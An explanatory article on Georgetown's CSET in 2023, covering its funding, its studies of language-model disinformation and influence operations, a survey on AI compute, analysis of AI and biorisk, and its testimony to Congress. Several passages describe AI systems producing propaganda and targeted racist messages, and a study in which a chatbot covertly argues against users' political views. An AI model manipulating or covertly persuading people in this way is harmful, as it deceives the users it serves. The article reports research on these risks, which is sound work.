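# Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in 2023: ChatGPT, Congress and the OpenAI board crisis

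## CSET when ChatGPT arrived

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a policy research group within Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service, in Washington. Its staff study how artificial intelligence, advanced computing and biotechnology affect national and international security, and they write mainly for American officials. The centre opened in early 2019, nearly four years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In 2023 its researchers wrote about language models and biological risk, testified to Congress, joined the Senate's closed AI Insight Forums and analysed President Biden's executive order on AI. In November 2023 a paper co-written by Helen Toner, CSET's director of strategy and a member of OpenAI's board, became part of a dispute between her and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

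### Founders and funders

Jason Matheny, the founding director, had previously run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. He started CSET with a grant of $55 million over five years from Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* explains the grant. The foundation's staff expected governments to act on AI more and more often, and wanted them to be well advised when they did. They also thought that national security officials cared too much about technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents. But they worried that useful advice might not yet be possible, and that a centre that drew attention to AI and security might bring on regulation too early. They wrote that they would have to reconsider their support if Matheny left.

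He left in 2021 for three technology and national security posts in the Biden White House, as CSET's *Former IARPA Head Lands Three New White House Tech Roles* reported. Dewey Murdick, the centre's director of data science and a former deputy chief scientist at the Department of Homeland Security, took over, at first as interim director. Open Philanthropy continued to fund the centre, adding $8 million in January 2021 and recommending another $38.9 million over three years that August. In *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*, Murdick told The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, that the first grant had been "basically a risk" and that the new one validated the model.

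Toner was on CSET's founding team. She had been a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy and had then lived in Beijing, studying Chinese AI as an affiliate of an Oxford research centre. At CSET she directed strategy and later also ran its Foundational Research Grants, which fund technical work by outside scientists on problems such as securing AI systems against adversaries. She succeeded Murdick as interim executive director in September 2025, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025), and CSET's *Our Team* now lists her as executive director.

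By the end of 2023 the centre had other donors, though none on the same scale. In its annual report for that year, CSET (2023) listed them by the size of their gifts:

| Amount | Donors |
|---|---|
| $100 million or more | Open Philanthropy |
| $1 million to $6 million | Musk Foundation; NobleReach Foundation; William & Flora Hewlett Foundation |
| $500,000 to $999,999 | Diller – von Furstenberg Foundation; Patrick J. McGovern Foundation |
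| $200,000 to $499,999 | Alfred P. Sloan Foundation; Effective Giving; Rob Granieri Fund; Rockefeller Foundation |
| $15,000 to $199,999 | Anonymous; the Chao Family |
| $2,500 to $14,999 | Timothy McDonald |

Open Philanthropy supplied at least four-fifths of the total, because the donors below the first row would have given only about $22 million together even if each gave the most its band allows. In CSET's announcement of the 2021 grant, Murdick said the money let researchers pursue the most important topics without short-term deliverables for a sponsor. That freedom is valuable in Washington, where many research groups depend on funding for individual projects. But the funding also left the centre dependent on one foundation with firm views about AI risk, and in the 2023 report Murdick named diversifying its funding as an aim for the following year.

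He made some progress in widening CSET's donor base. CSET's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists new donors in the smaller bands, among them Microsoft, Google Research and the National Science Foundation. But the top band in that list starts at $10 million instead of $100 million, so readers can no longer see how much more Open Philanthropy gave than everyone else. The list of gifts for 2025 alone, in CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), does not include Open Philanthropy. Google's charitable arm and a donor named Craig Falls are at the top with more than $1 million each, and Apple and Nvidia appear lower down. Some of the new donors make the chips and models that CSET's researchers study, which also raises a question about its independence.

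### How the centre works

CSET employs data scientists, software engineers, survey specialists and translators alongside policy analysts, and much of its research starts from records that few others have examined. In 2023, for instance, Emily Weinstein and Ngor Luong identified more than 160 American investors in Chinese AI companies. Another team used procurement records to compare what the US and Chinese militaries were buying. A survey of more than 400 AI researchers gave the centre reason to question the view, held by some in the industry, that computing power was the only thing limiting AI progress.

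Translation is the centre's other speciality. By the end of 2023 it had translated 510 documents, most of them Chinese, and put 192 of them on its website, including China's 14th Five-Year Plan and the industrial strategy "Made in China 2025". Each comes with a synopsis and notes on terminology. Outside officials can also request translations. In 2023 the centre also released Scout, an online tool that uses machine translation, language models and human review to summarise Chinese technology news.

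Much of this reaches officials in private briefings. According to CSET's *Funding Policy*, the research agenda comes partly from questions that policymakers send in and partly from what the staff think is worth studying. The same page prohibits lobbying and policy advocacy, though CSET's authors may assess which actions would serve security. In practice, such assessment is close to advocacy. In its 2023 annual report, CSET counts it as a success that Biden's order on outbound investment reflected some of Weinstein and Luong's recommendations.

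### Why Washington wanted explanations

A large language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. CSET's *Large Language Models (LLMs)*, a 2023 post with the centre's engineer James Dunham, explains how one works. Software splits the user's text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns them into numbers. The model estimates how plausible various next tokens are, picks one from the plausible candidates, adds it to the text and repeats the process until stopping looks like the best continuation. Its estimates depend on parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts repeatedly until the predictions are good. To make ChatGPT, OpenAI further trained a model called GPT-3.5 on example conversations and on human grades of its answers. Nothing in the procedure checks whether a sentence is true, which helps explain why a fluent system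 also makes things up.

Little of this was new to specialists in November 2022, but ChatGPT let anyone with a browser try the technology. CSET's researchers had needed OpenAI's permission to use the earlier GPT-3 for a study in 2021. On 24 January, Axios (2023) gave a whole edition of its morning newsletter to the chatbot and compared the public's fascination with it to the iPhone's debut in 2007. By then Google's executives had declared a "code red" over the threat to their search business, and Microsoft was planning to invest $10 billion in OpenAI. Members of Congress and agency staff now had to form opinions about a technology that the public was already using, and few had anyone on hand who could explain how it worked.

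In CSET's *What Are Generative AI, Large Language Models, and Foundation Models?*, Toner answered a question about how the three terms differ. Generative AI is any system whose main function is to produce content, such as text, images or sound. A language model works with language. A foundation model is a broad system on which developers build more specific ones, as OpenAI built ChatGPT on GPT-3.5. The categories overlap and have no sharp technical borders, so Toner advised anyone who needs a precise definition to spell out what it covers. She also disclosed in the post that she was an unpaid member of OpenAI's board.

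### How much of a turn was 2023?

CSET reported that during the year it had 63 full-time staff, published more than 50 reports and more than 50 blog posts and commentaries, gave over 300 briefings and testified eight times. Its newsletter, policy.ai, passed 11,000 subscribers. CSET also counted more than 600 "engagements with decision-makers". The items listed under that total are the briefings, the testimonies and over 300 media interviews or quotes, which add up to just over 600, so about half of the engagements seem to have been with journalists.

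All of these numbers measure activity rather than influence, since a briefing counts the same whether or not the official acted on it. Citations are somewhat better evidence of influence. The White House's 2023 plan for AI research, for example, referred directly to work by CSET's Ali Crawford on prize competitions. But a citation doesn't show whether the government would have done the same without that work.

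Demand for CSET's expertise rose. In the spring of 2023 alone, its press page listed articles by its people on chatbots in TIME and The Hill, and their comments on AI to the Associated Press, the Financial Times and Politico. The centre changed how it wrote in response. Murdick described blog posts and one-page versions of reports as experiments in answering decision-makers faster, and in January the newsletter added an "Expert Take", a short comment from a staff member on a piece of news.

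CSET's subjects changed much less. In the January newsletter, CSET (2023) led with ChatGPT and the alarm at Google, then covered chip subsidies in China, Taiwan and South Korea, and a translated notice about a Chinese crackdown on mobile apps. CSET soon used the "Expert Take" to cover chip export controls and a US declaration on military AI. In June, CSET and the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, published the second part of a series on how the United States might cut off China's access to advanced chips through cloud computing. The year's testimony covered AI, Chinese workforce training and North Korea's illicit IT business. None of the four reports that staff chose to feature in the annual report is specifically about language models. They are the study of American investors, the study of military purchases, a report on technology companies in the Ukraine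 war and a framework for classifying harms from AI.

A comparison with 2022 also suggests that what changed in 2023 was mostly CSET's audience and format. In a letter reviewing 2022, Murdick had listed work on chips, export controls, visas for technical talent and Chinese AI as CSET's main achievements, and the topics already included misuse of language models. Some research in 2023 was new, notably a July workshop with Google DeepMind on the risks of the most advanced systems. CSET was built to study chips, talent and China, but it had staff who could answer when many more people began asking about chatbots. Hiring did not surge with this interest. The letter mentions 21 new staff in 2022, and the report for 2023 lists ten new full-time employees.

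### An 18-month head start?

Murdick made a stronger claim in the annual report, writing that the centre's May 2021 disinformation work gave policymakers an "18-month head start" on ChatGPT and what it meant for disinformation. That work was CSET's *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, and ChatGPT did come out 18 months later.

The researchers had tested whether GPT-3 could write material for disinformation campaigns, using six tasks common in them. A person often wrote the prompts and chose among the results. GPT-3 did best at the simplest task, writing many varied short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial, with little human help. It could expand a headline into a story that fitted a given worldview, more consistently after extra training. It did reasonably well at rewriting news articles with a new slant, though that test was small. It easily imitated the style of the QAnon conspiracy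 theory, but the researchers could not say how potential followers would react. With a person's help, it produced within minutes messages aimed at particular racial or religious groups, which used stereotypes and racist language.

The last task, persuasion, produced the most striking result. After survey respondents read five short messages on sanctions against China, written by GPT-3 and selected by people, the share opposed to sanctions doubled. This is evidence that the text could change survey answers immediately after reading. It is much weaker evidence about a real campaign, where messages compete for attention and opinions have time to revert. The researchers called their results a low-end estimate of what such systems could do, since a hostile government would have more resources and fewer scruples, but they described the danger as plausible, not inevitable. Because GPT-3's prose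 was so hard to distinguish from human writing, they advised defenders to target the fake accounts spreading it instead of trying to work out who or what had written it.

The forecast holds up well, and it was public. Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) covered the study on the day of its release, and Breaking Defense (2021) covered it for a military readership that September. But CSET was not alone. Eight months before the study, *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (2020) gave a similar warning about extremist propaganda, building on 2019 tests of GPT-2 by CTEC, a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute. Tech Policy Press' *Assessing the Risks of Language Model Deepfakes to Democracy* noted that Renée DiResta of the Stanford Internet Observatory was also worried about bulk synthetic text. CSET's head start was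 also limited to one misuse, and the study did not anticipate a free chatbot with a mass public. The researchers were thinking chiefly of governments such as China's and Russia's, which they believed could run a system like GPT-3 and, with more difficulty, train one.

Murdick's claim that policymakers got the head start is harder to support, because CSET's own accounts give no example of anyone in government using those 18 months. In his letter on 2022, he ties the centre's work on visas, chips and telecoms equipment to specific government decisions, but for disinformation he mentions only webinars and reports. The centre lists a White House briefing on disinformation among its highlights, but that took place in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release. The briefing covered a newer report on influence operations, which grew out of a workshop that CSET held with OpenAI and Stanford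 researchers in October 2021.

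## What CSET's research said about language models and biological risk

### How propagandists might use language models

The White House briefing drew on *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023). Its six authors defined an influence operation as a covert or deceptive effort to change what a target audience thinks, whether or not the message is true. Many of their ideas came from the October 2021 workshop, where 30 specialists in disinformation and machine learning discussed the problem for two days. A workshop is a sensible way to start when there are few real cases to study. It can collect informed views on what could happen, but it can't establish how likely any of it is. The authors called the task speculative, claimed no consensus among the participants and warned that some participants worked for AI developers.

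They grouped the changes they expected under three headings that disinformation researchers already used: actors, behaviour and content. Cheap text would attract more propagandists and give an advantage to firms that sell propaganda for hire. In a small early example, a Harvard medical student had submitted comments written by GPT-2 to a public consultation on Medicaid in Idaho, and volunteers could not tell them from comments written by people. As for behaviour, campaigns could grow without hiring writers and try tactics that would be too expensive with human staff, such as a chatbot that argues with each target separately. Content would improve because a language model would help foreign operators avoid misusing idioms and pasting the same message into many accounts, two mistakes that often expose them.

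The report includes a short calculation of when a model saves money. Suppose a person can write L_h posts an hour or review L_r posts written by a model, and a fraction p of the model's posts are usable. A usable post takes 1/L_h hours to write or 1/(p × L_r) hours to find by reviewing. If running the model costs almost nothing, the model is cheaper whenever L_r/L_h > 1/p. When one post in five is usable, the reviewer only has to read more than five posts in the time it takes to write one, which is easy. But the calculation covers only the writing, and a campaign also needs accounts that look real and people who will read its posts.

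Goldstein and colleagues organised countermeasures around what a propagandist needs:

| What the propagandist needs | Examples of countermeasures |
|---|---|
| A capable model | Developers build models that stick closer to facts; governments control access to AI hardware |
| Access to the model | AI companies restrict use; developers agree norms for releasing models |
| A way to distribute the text | Platforms and AI companies work together to identify it; platforms ask for proof that a poster is a person |
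| An audience that believes it | Institutions teach media literacy; developers offer AI tools that help readers |

The authors did not endorse any of these measures, and they expected that no reasonable set of them would completely stop propagandists from using language models. Access was already hard to control, because by July 2022 a group called BigScience had released a model as large as GPT-3 for anyone to download. The authors also listed as an open question when easy tools for generating text would reach the public, which ChatGPT's release had largely settled by the time the report came out.

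### What later experiments found

The forecast that machine-written messages would become more persuasive has held up and now looks cautious. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and then rated their agreement again. The AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite debaters, although the debaters included four world champions and had an average of eight hours of paid preparation. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found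 with 19,145 participants that AI is also more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come mostly from quantity. Debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write, while the AI systems answered almost at once with 294. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The 2023 report put more weight on tailoring messages to the reader, though it described the added effect as uncertain. So far, tailoring seems to add little. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that neither tailored messages nor a conversation with the AI had much more effect than a single generic message.

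In experiments like these, researchers assign people to a persuasive message or conversation, but outside a study people can stop reading or leave the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tried something closer to a covert campaign. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. The result suggests that the hard part of persuasion is getting people to sit through the argument, though the experiment covered only one policy and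 one point could still matter in a close vote.

Evidence from real campaigns supports the same conclusion. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had shut down five covert operations, run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that used its models. None seemed to have gained a meaningfully larger audience by using them. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the persuasive power AI shows in experiments has still not appeared outside them, and *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) also suggests that real influence may be harder to achieve. This evidence is limited because researchers are least likely to find the covert campaigns that succeed. Still, Goldstein and colleagues were right that propagandists would adopt language models, and wise not to promise that the propaganda would work. The later evidence also favours countermeasures against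 distribution over attempts to control who can generate text.

### A roundtable on the next generation of models

CSET used the same method for its July 2023 workshop with Google DeepMind, a virtual roundtable on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. The resulting report, *Skating to Where the Puck Is Going*, lists five ways developers were extending language models: adding images and other media, letting models use software tools, deepening their reasoning and planning, enlarging their memories, and having AI systems interact with each other. All five are now ordinary features of leading systems. The forecast was a safe one because developers were already working on each of them, but it gave officials a better idea of what was coming than that summer's chatbots did.

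Participants also discussed tests for dangerous capabilities, such as knowing how to make weapons or being able to deceive people. They considered these tests a useful early warning but not a complete way to manage risk. Several worried that too much responsibility lay with industry. CSET's *Summary of “Skating to Where the Puck is Going”* recommends more technical expertise inside government, reporting requirements, outside auditors and plans for AI accidents. Google DeepMind, an AI developer, co-hosted the discussion, and CSET presented these points as themes from it, not as either organization's position.

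### Talent or computing power?

For CSET's *The Main Resource Is the Human* (2023), Micah Musser and four colleagues surveyed AI researchers in the United States about what limited their work. The answer mattered for US policy because export controls aimed to restrict China's access to advanced chips, and a proposed national research resource would have spent $2.25 billion, largely in the belief that American researchers needed more computing power.

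According to *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024), the survey team found email addresses for 27,172 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences and for 3,894 people working on AI in industry. They received 410 complete responses, about two-thirds of them from academics, and 123 partial ones. Specialised knowledge, talent or skills were very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, according to 90% of respondents, while 52% said the same of large amounts of computing power. If their budgets doubled, 52% said they would first hire people, and about a fifth said they would first buy more or better computing power.

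Computing power still mattered. In the previous two years, 76% of respondents had at least sometimes revised a project because they lacked it, though 43% had never rejected one for that reason. CSET concluded that governments could not rely on computing power alone to speed up or slow down AI research and should also invest in people.

This is good evidence of what the typical researcher wanted in mid-2022, but it has limits. The respondents made up fewer than 2% of the names on the team's lists and may differ from the people who didn't answer. People are also likely to say that skill matters to their own best work. More importantly, a survey gives a robotics professor's answer the same weight as that of someone training the world's largest language model. Respondents who used the most computing power were also the most worried about getting enough of it, and Gelles and colleagues acknowledged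 that a lack of it was holding back work on large general-purpose models.

That exception turned out to matter more than the average. In a 2023 article for The Hill, Musser urged policymakers to consider the whole field instead of "a few important but anomalous language models". Those models have since become the main subject of AI policy. The notice for a CSET event that May, *How Important Is Compute to the Future of AI*, also said that growth in the computing needs of the largest models was slowing. That claim has held up poorly, as the leading developers have kept building bigger data centres to train and run their models. CSET's advice on talent may still be right for most of the field, but the survey was a poor guide to what would drive progress in the most advanced models.

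### Novices, scientists and biological weapons

In July 2023 prominent AI researchers and executives warned Congress that AI could help people make biological weapons. But in his testimony that September, Murdick described chatbots as a convenience and not a "game-changing enabler". Stephanie Batalis, a biotechnology researcher at CSET, wrote about the subject for *Foreign Policy* in November and made a fuller case in a CSET explainer, *AI and Biorisk*. The explainer began with what people could do without AI, then considered what general chatbots and biological design tools would add. Biological design tools are specialised models that predict or design biological molecules.

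| | Without AI | With a chatbot | With a biological design tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Novice** | More likely to attempt a known pathogen or toxin than a new one | Finds and understands information more easily | Unlikely to use it successfully |
| **Trained scientist** | Can already make known agents and modify them | Saves time on routine tasks but gains no new core ability | Could design new or more dangerous agents more efficiently |

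The middle column is close to Murdick's position. Batalis thought a chatbot could spare a novice the work of learning technical terms and comparing sources, but she found no clear evidence that it was better than an internet search. Chatbots also make mistakes. She also warned that people who had assumed biological weapons were beyond them might pursue them because they believed a chatbot could help. She saw more potential for harm in design tools, especially for creating new threats, but using them in 2023 required knowledge of both biology and programming.

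Batalis's central conclusion was that biological harm was already possible without AI, even for non-experts. As evidence that many people learn the basic science, she noted that hundreds of thousands of American high-school students take Advanced Placement Biology each year, and that more than 75,000 people had entered iGEM, an international synthetic biology competition. But she also stressed that information is not enough, because producing a biological agent is a long process that takes practical skill. This somewhat weakens her first point, because if practical skill is the main barrier, the wide availability of textbooks doesn't show that a novice could succeed. The important question is then whether a chatbot can make up for missing laboratory experience. Desk analysis can't settle that. It requires comparing people working with and without AI, as a panel that CSET convened in June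 2024 recommended.

The research group Active Site ran such a comparison in the summer of 2025. It randomly assigned 153 novices to do harmless laboratory work with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. About 5% of the group with AI completed the core series of tasks, compared with about 7% of the other group, but the difference was not meaningful. The group with AI did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but the trial was too small to show whether that was more than chance.

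AI companies had become more cautious by then. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent in July, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. These precautions are compatible with the trial's results, since the trial measured what novices managed to do and the companies were responding to risks they could not rule out.

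Murdick's description was therefore reasonable for the chatbots of 2023, and the trial gives it some support for novices as late as mid-2025, but it would be a mistake to apply it to the end of 2026. Batalis limited her analysis to the tools of autumn 2023. She noted that it would change if chatbots could turn a plain request into the right use of a design tool and then explain the results, because beginners could then do more with such tools. She judged early attempts at this too immature to fully enable a beginner. Leading models now routinely operate other software, so the entry in her table for novices using design tools most needs reassessment.

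### Screening orders for DNA

Batalis also pointed out that a biological design on a computer harms nobody until someone makes it. This is the main argument for DNA synthesis screening, the safeguard that CSET's biosecurity researchers favoured. Scientists routinely order custom DNA from commercial suppliers, and screening means the supplier checks the order and the customer's identity. The check is useful whether a dangerous order began with a chatbot, a design tool or a scientific paper.

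American suppliers had no legal duty to screen in 2023. The Department of Health and Human Services had issued only non-binding guidance, in 2010, which it updated in 2023. Most suppliers had committed to screening through an industry consortium. In a November 2023 post by Batalis and her colleague Vikram Venkatram, CSET welcomed the change that President Biden's executive order had just made. Section 4.4 required the White House science office to write a screening framework, and required researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that followed it. The Department of Homeland Security was to arrange tests of the system and report on them every year. The section also commissioned two studies of how AI might affect biological risk.

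Batalis and Venkatram expected the rule to cover most biological research, but they saw an obvious gap, since someone planning an attack alone is unlikely to apply for a federal grant. They wrote that Congress would have to make screening universal if the government was worried about such people. The gap may be a little narrower than it sounds, because a supplier that adopts screening to keep its university customers might well screen all its orders. But the rule gave suppliers without federally funded customers no incentive to screen.

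The science office produced its framework in 2024. CSET's June panel saw it as real progress after years of voluntary measures, but expected trouble putting it into practice. The danger of a DNA sequence depends partly on how someone will use it, so it is hard to decide which orders to flag. Suppliers also had little guidance on which customers have a legitimate need for a risky sequence. A universal mandate would face both problems on a larger scale, which the 2023 post did not discuss.

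The framework soon lost its political backing. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, and in May he signed an order on biological research that gave the science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The office missed that deadline, which left suppliers and universities unsure what the government would require. CSET had argued for a law because Biden's order covered too few buyers. The events of 2025 added another reason, since a president can withdraw a predecessor's order far more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

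## What CSET told Congress and the White House

### Three goals that can conflict

On 22 June 2023 Murdick testified at a House Science Committee hearing on AI and the national interest. In his statement, *Written Testimony of Dr. Dewey Murdick* (2023), he grouped what he heard American leaders asking for into three goals: speeding up innovation at home ("run faster"), holding back adversaries in crucial technologies ("tech protect"), and making sure the AI people use is safe and secure ("consumer safety").

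Murdick used export controls on chips to show how a policy that serves one goal can damage another. The controls are meant to protect technology, since Chinese developers should find it harder to build powerful AI if they can't buy the most advanced chips. But American chip companies also lose customers, so they may invest less in developing those chips. The controls might not slow China down if its companies find workarounds. According to the hearing transcript, the House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Murdick told members of a precedent in which American satellite makers lost market share after US rules stopped them dealing with China. European and Japanese companies had responded by developing satellites that fell outside the American rules.

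Murdick recommended measuring the effects of each policy and adjusting it accordingly. Officials would check whether the controls had really cut off an adversary and what they had cost American firms. He said the government had no comprehensive way of doing this. His advice was sensible, but it left Congress with the hardest decision, which was how much lost American business to accept for a given delay in China. Even perfect measurements would not settle that, and Murdick did not say whether he would tighten or loosen the controls.

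Recent evidence suggests he was right to expect mixed effects. In November 2026 The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double if it loses all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. The following month TechNode reported that DeepSeek, another Chinese lab, was already serving substantial live traffic for one of its models on Huawei chips. The controls can apparently slow Chinese labs, but these labs have a growing domestic alternative.

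### Proposals for Congress

The longest part of Murdick's June statement was about people. He wanted AI lessons in schools, a bigger role for community colleges, federal hiring rules that gave credit for AI certificates, and a targeted immigration programme for skilled workers. He also proposed three ways to collect information about AI quickly:

- Developers and users would report harmful incidents, some voluntarily and some because the law required it.
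- Officials would look into the data and models behind high-stakes uses, such as software that advises judges on sentencing.
- The government would encourage outside audits and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave so that its developers can fix the flaws.

States have since written some of this into law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in July 2026. These laws cover a small group of companies, whereas Murdick was also thinking of ordinary software that makes important decisions about people.

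He was more hesitant about a new AI agency. He thought such an agency could check how existing agencies oversee AI, direct urgent problems to the right place and fill gaps between specialist regulators. But he wanted Congress to work out first which existing powers needed extending and who should hold them. He also asked how the government would pay for the agency, how it would keep large companies from capturing it, and whether it could adapt an existing body instead. Congress would need to know how long the work would take and how to keep using the expertise of regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration.

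Murdick was blunter about the software industry. He wrote that companies often release software without thorough testing and use licence agreements to avoid responsibility when it fails, and he wanted both practices to change. On AI itself, his list of questions was useful preparation for a law, but other witnesses asked for more. At a Senate hearing in September, Jeff Alstott of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, made a proposal that was much closer to a law. Independent assessors would examine the most advanced models before, during and after training, and the government could stop a developer from releasing a model that was not safe enough.

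### Which threats should come first?

The September hearing, on the 19th, was before a Senate subcommittee on emerging threats. In a second statement, *Written testimony of Dr. Dewey Murdick* (2023), he suggested three questions for officials who constantly hear warnings about new technology:

1. Which technologies exist now or will exist soon, and would have the largest effects on security, the economy and society?
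2. Does the government have the plans, powers and tools to respond, and which of them can it easily update?
3. Can it change those plans as circumstances change, and will it know when to do so?

By this test, AI-written phishing messages and disinformation ranked high because criminals and hostile governments could already use them. Murdick gave a lower rank to the danger of chatbots helping amateurs make pathogens, and preferred mandatory screening of DNA orders. He told senators that superintelligent AI did not exist and that nobody really knew how to build it, so for now he wanted research and a system for spotting important developments. Quantum computers able to break today's encryption might be decades away, but he advised the government to keep moving to encryption that such computers could not easily crack.

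The quantum example shows a gap in the method. A distant threat can deserve early action if precautions are slow to put in place or the damage would be severe enough. Murdick's questions cover timing and impact, but not how to weigh an unlikely catastrophe against a smaller harm that is already happening.

Mitt Romney, the subcommittee's senior Republican, told the three witnesses that he understood about half of what they recommended, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's transcript, *Advanced Technology* (2023). He doubted that senators could draft safeguards for each stage of AI development and asked which agency should be in charge. Murdick had already suggested that people might need to learn when to trust certain models and then get a licence to use them, much as drivers do.

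### Puglisi, Hannas and the rest of the year's testimony

Most of the testimony that CSET listed for 2023 was about China, skilled workers or both:

| Date | Witness | Audience | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Dahlia Peterson and Anna Puglisi | US-China Economic and Security Review Commission | Chinese education and workforce training |
| 22 June | Dewey Murdick | House Science Committee | AI policy |
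| 29 June | CSET researchers and alumni | National Academies | International talent programmes |
| 27 July | Jenny Jun | House Foreign Affairs subcommittee | North Korea's illicit IT business |
| 7 September | Anna Puglisi | Senate Energy Committee | Security of research at government laboratories |
| 19 September | Dewey Murdick | Senate Homeland Security subcommittee | Ranking threats from new technology |
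| 19 October | William Hannas | House Judiciary subcommittee | Chinese technology transfer and AI |

Puglisi, a former US counterintelligence officer for East Asia, testified at a Senate hearing about recent advances in AI and the Department of Energy. FedScoop's *At Senate hearing, lawmakers zero in on federal AI research goals, risks* (2023) lists misinformation, supercomputers and wildfires among the topics. Puglisi spoke about why China targets the department's laboratories. In CSET's *Testimony Before the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources*, she argued that China blurs the line between civilian and military research, and that its scientists must hand over information if their government asks. She wanted policies for protecting research to take this into account, and she warned against ethnic profiling. The lessons she set out at the start did not include generative AI,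 and she treated AI as one more technology that China might acquire from American laboratories.

The House Judiciary Committee's *IP and Strategic Competition with China* (2023) records the opening remarks of Hannas, a former CIA officer and CSET's lead analyst. He spoke mainly about how China obtains foreign technology, often by means that are not clearly illegal. He called American efforts to monitor foreign science "pathetic" and said that China, by its own count, employed more than 100,000 people to follow research abroad using public sources. He asked Congress for a national science and technology analysis centre, preferably outside the intelligence agencies, and attached 18 other proposals to his written statement.

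Murdick had also asked for a well-funded government team to track technology from public information. The two men had spent years on such work in government, and the case for it is good. CSET also specialises in it, so its experts were recommending their own kind of work to Congress.

### A forecast about China

Murdick told both hearings that large language models were unlikely to be a priority for China. In June he said the Communist Party would not want a system that might bring up the Tiananmen Square massacre or compare Xi Jinping to Winnie the Pooh. He expected China to concentrate on surveillance and military command instead. In September he told senators that progress in language models might matter less to competition with China than they thought. He still called China a peer that would never be far ahead or far behind.

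There was already evidence against the forecast. Baidu had opened its chatbot, Ernie, to the Chinese public on 31 August, nearly three weeks before the Senate hearing. At the October hearing John Brennan of Scale AI, an American company that supplies training data, said China had launched 79 large language models since 2020. China had also issued interim rules for generative AI. Murdick saw such rules as a sign of reluctance, but they also give companies a way to release products the government will accept.

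Hannas disagreed with the forecast's reassuring implication. He told the October hearing that his team took no comfort from China's apparent lag in language models. He said China was not far behind, could use such models without having the best ones, and could copy or steal what it lacked. Most importantly, in his view, it was pursuing other routes to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks.

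By late 2026 Murdick's forecast had clearly failed. The best models that anyone can download are Chinese, and they trail the strongest American systems by months. Private companies built many of them, so their success alone doesn't prove that the Party cared about language models in 2023. But the Chinese government allowed their release, and in August 2025 the State Council adopted a plan to spread AI throughout the economy. Murdick was right that the Party would insist on controlling what chatbots say, but he wrongly assumed that this would keep them from becoming a priority. Developers could train models to avoid forbidden subjects and could filter their answers.

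Hannas's first two reasons have held up well, but the one he thought most important has not so far, because Chinese labs caught up mainly by building language models, as American labs did.

Senators heard more about China's pursuit of AGI from Huey-Meei Chang, who had edited a book on Chinese AI with Hannas. She took part in the AI Insight Forums, the closed meetings with experts that Senator Chuck Schumer and three colleagues held that autumn. The timeline in CSET's annual report lists Chang, Daniel Chou and Puglisi as participants on 6 December, when the subjects were AI risk and national security, but not which session each attended. The report's narrative mentions only Chang. Her briefing came less than three months after Murdick told another group of senators that language models were less relevant to the competition. The two views are compatible if China pursues AGI by other means,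 as Hannas believed, but a senator who heard only Chang would have come away with a very different sense of urgency from one who heard only Murdick.

The four senators published their conclusions in May 2024 as *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*. They had heard from more than 150 people, so it is hard to credit any of the conclusions to CSET.

### Tracking the executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, on 30 October 2023. It gave federal agencies more than 100 tasks. Ronnie Kinoshita, Luke Koslosky and Tessa Baker of CSET built a public tracker, which they describe in *The Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2024). For each task with a deadline, the tracker listed the agency responsible, the others that had to help and the due date. It also included a calendar of the due dates and a table of the government's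 requests for public comment. CSET last updated the data on 3 May 2024. The tracker's web address misnumbers the order as 14410.

The tracker made a long order easier to follow. It also supported the main worry among CSET's staff, that agencies had too much to do in the time allowed. In a post on the order's safety provisions, CSET summarised its researchers' reactions, which it said were not necessarily the centre's own view. The researchers thought finishing any of the work within the year would be an accomplishment, especially without extra money. They were particularly concerned about the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a small agency that writes technical standards. At least six provisions named it, and the researchers thought it would probably need more staff and funding.

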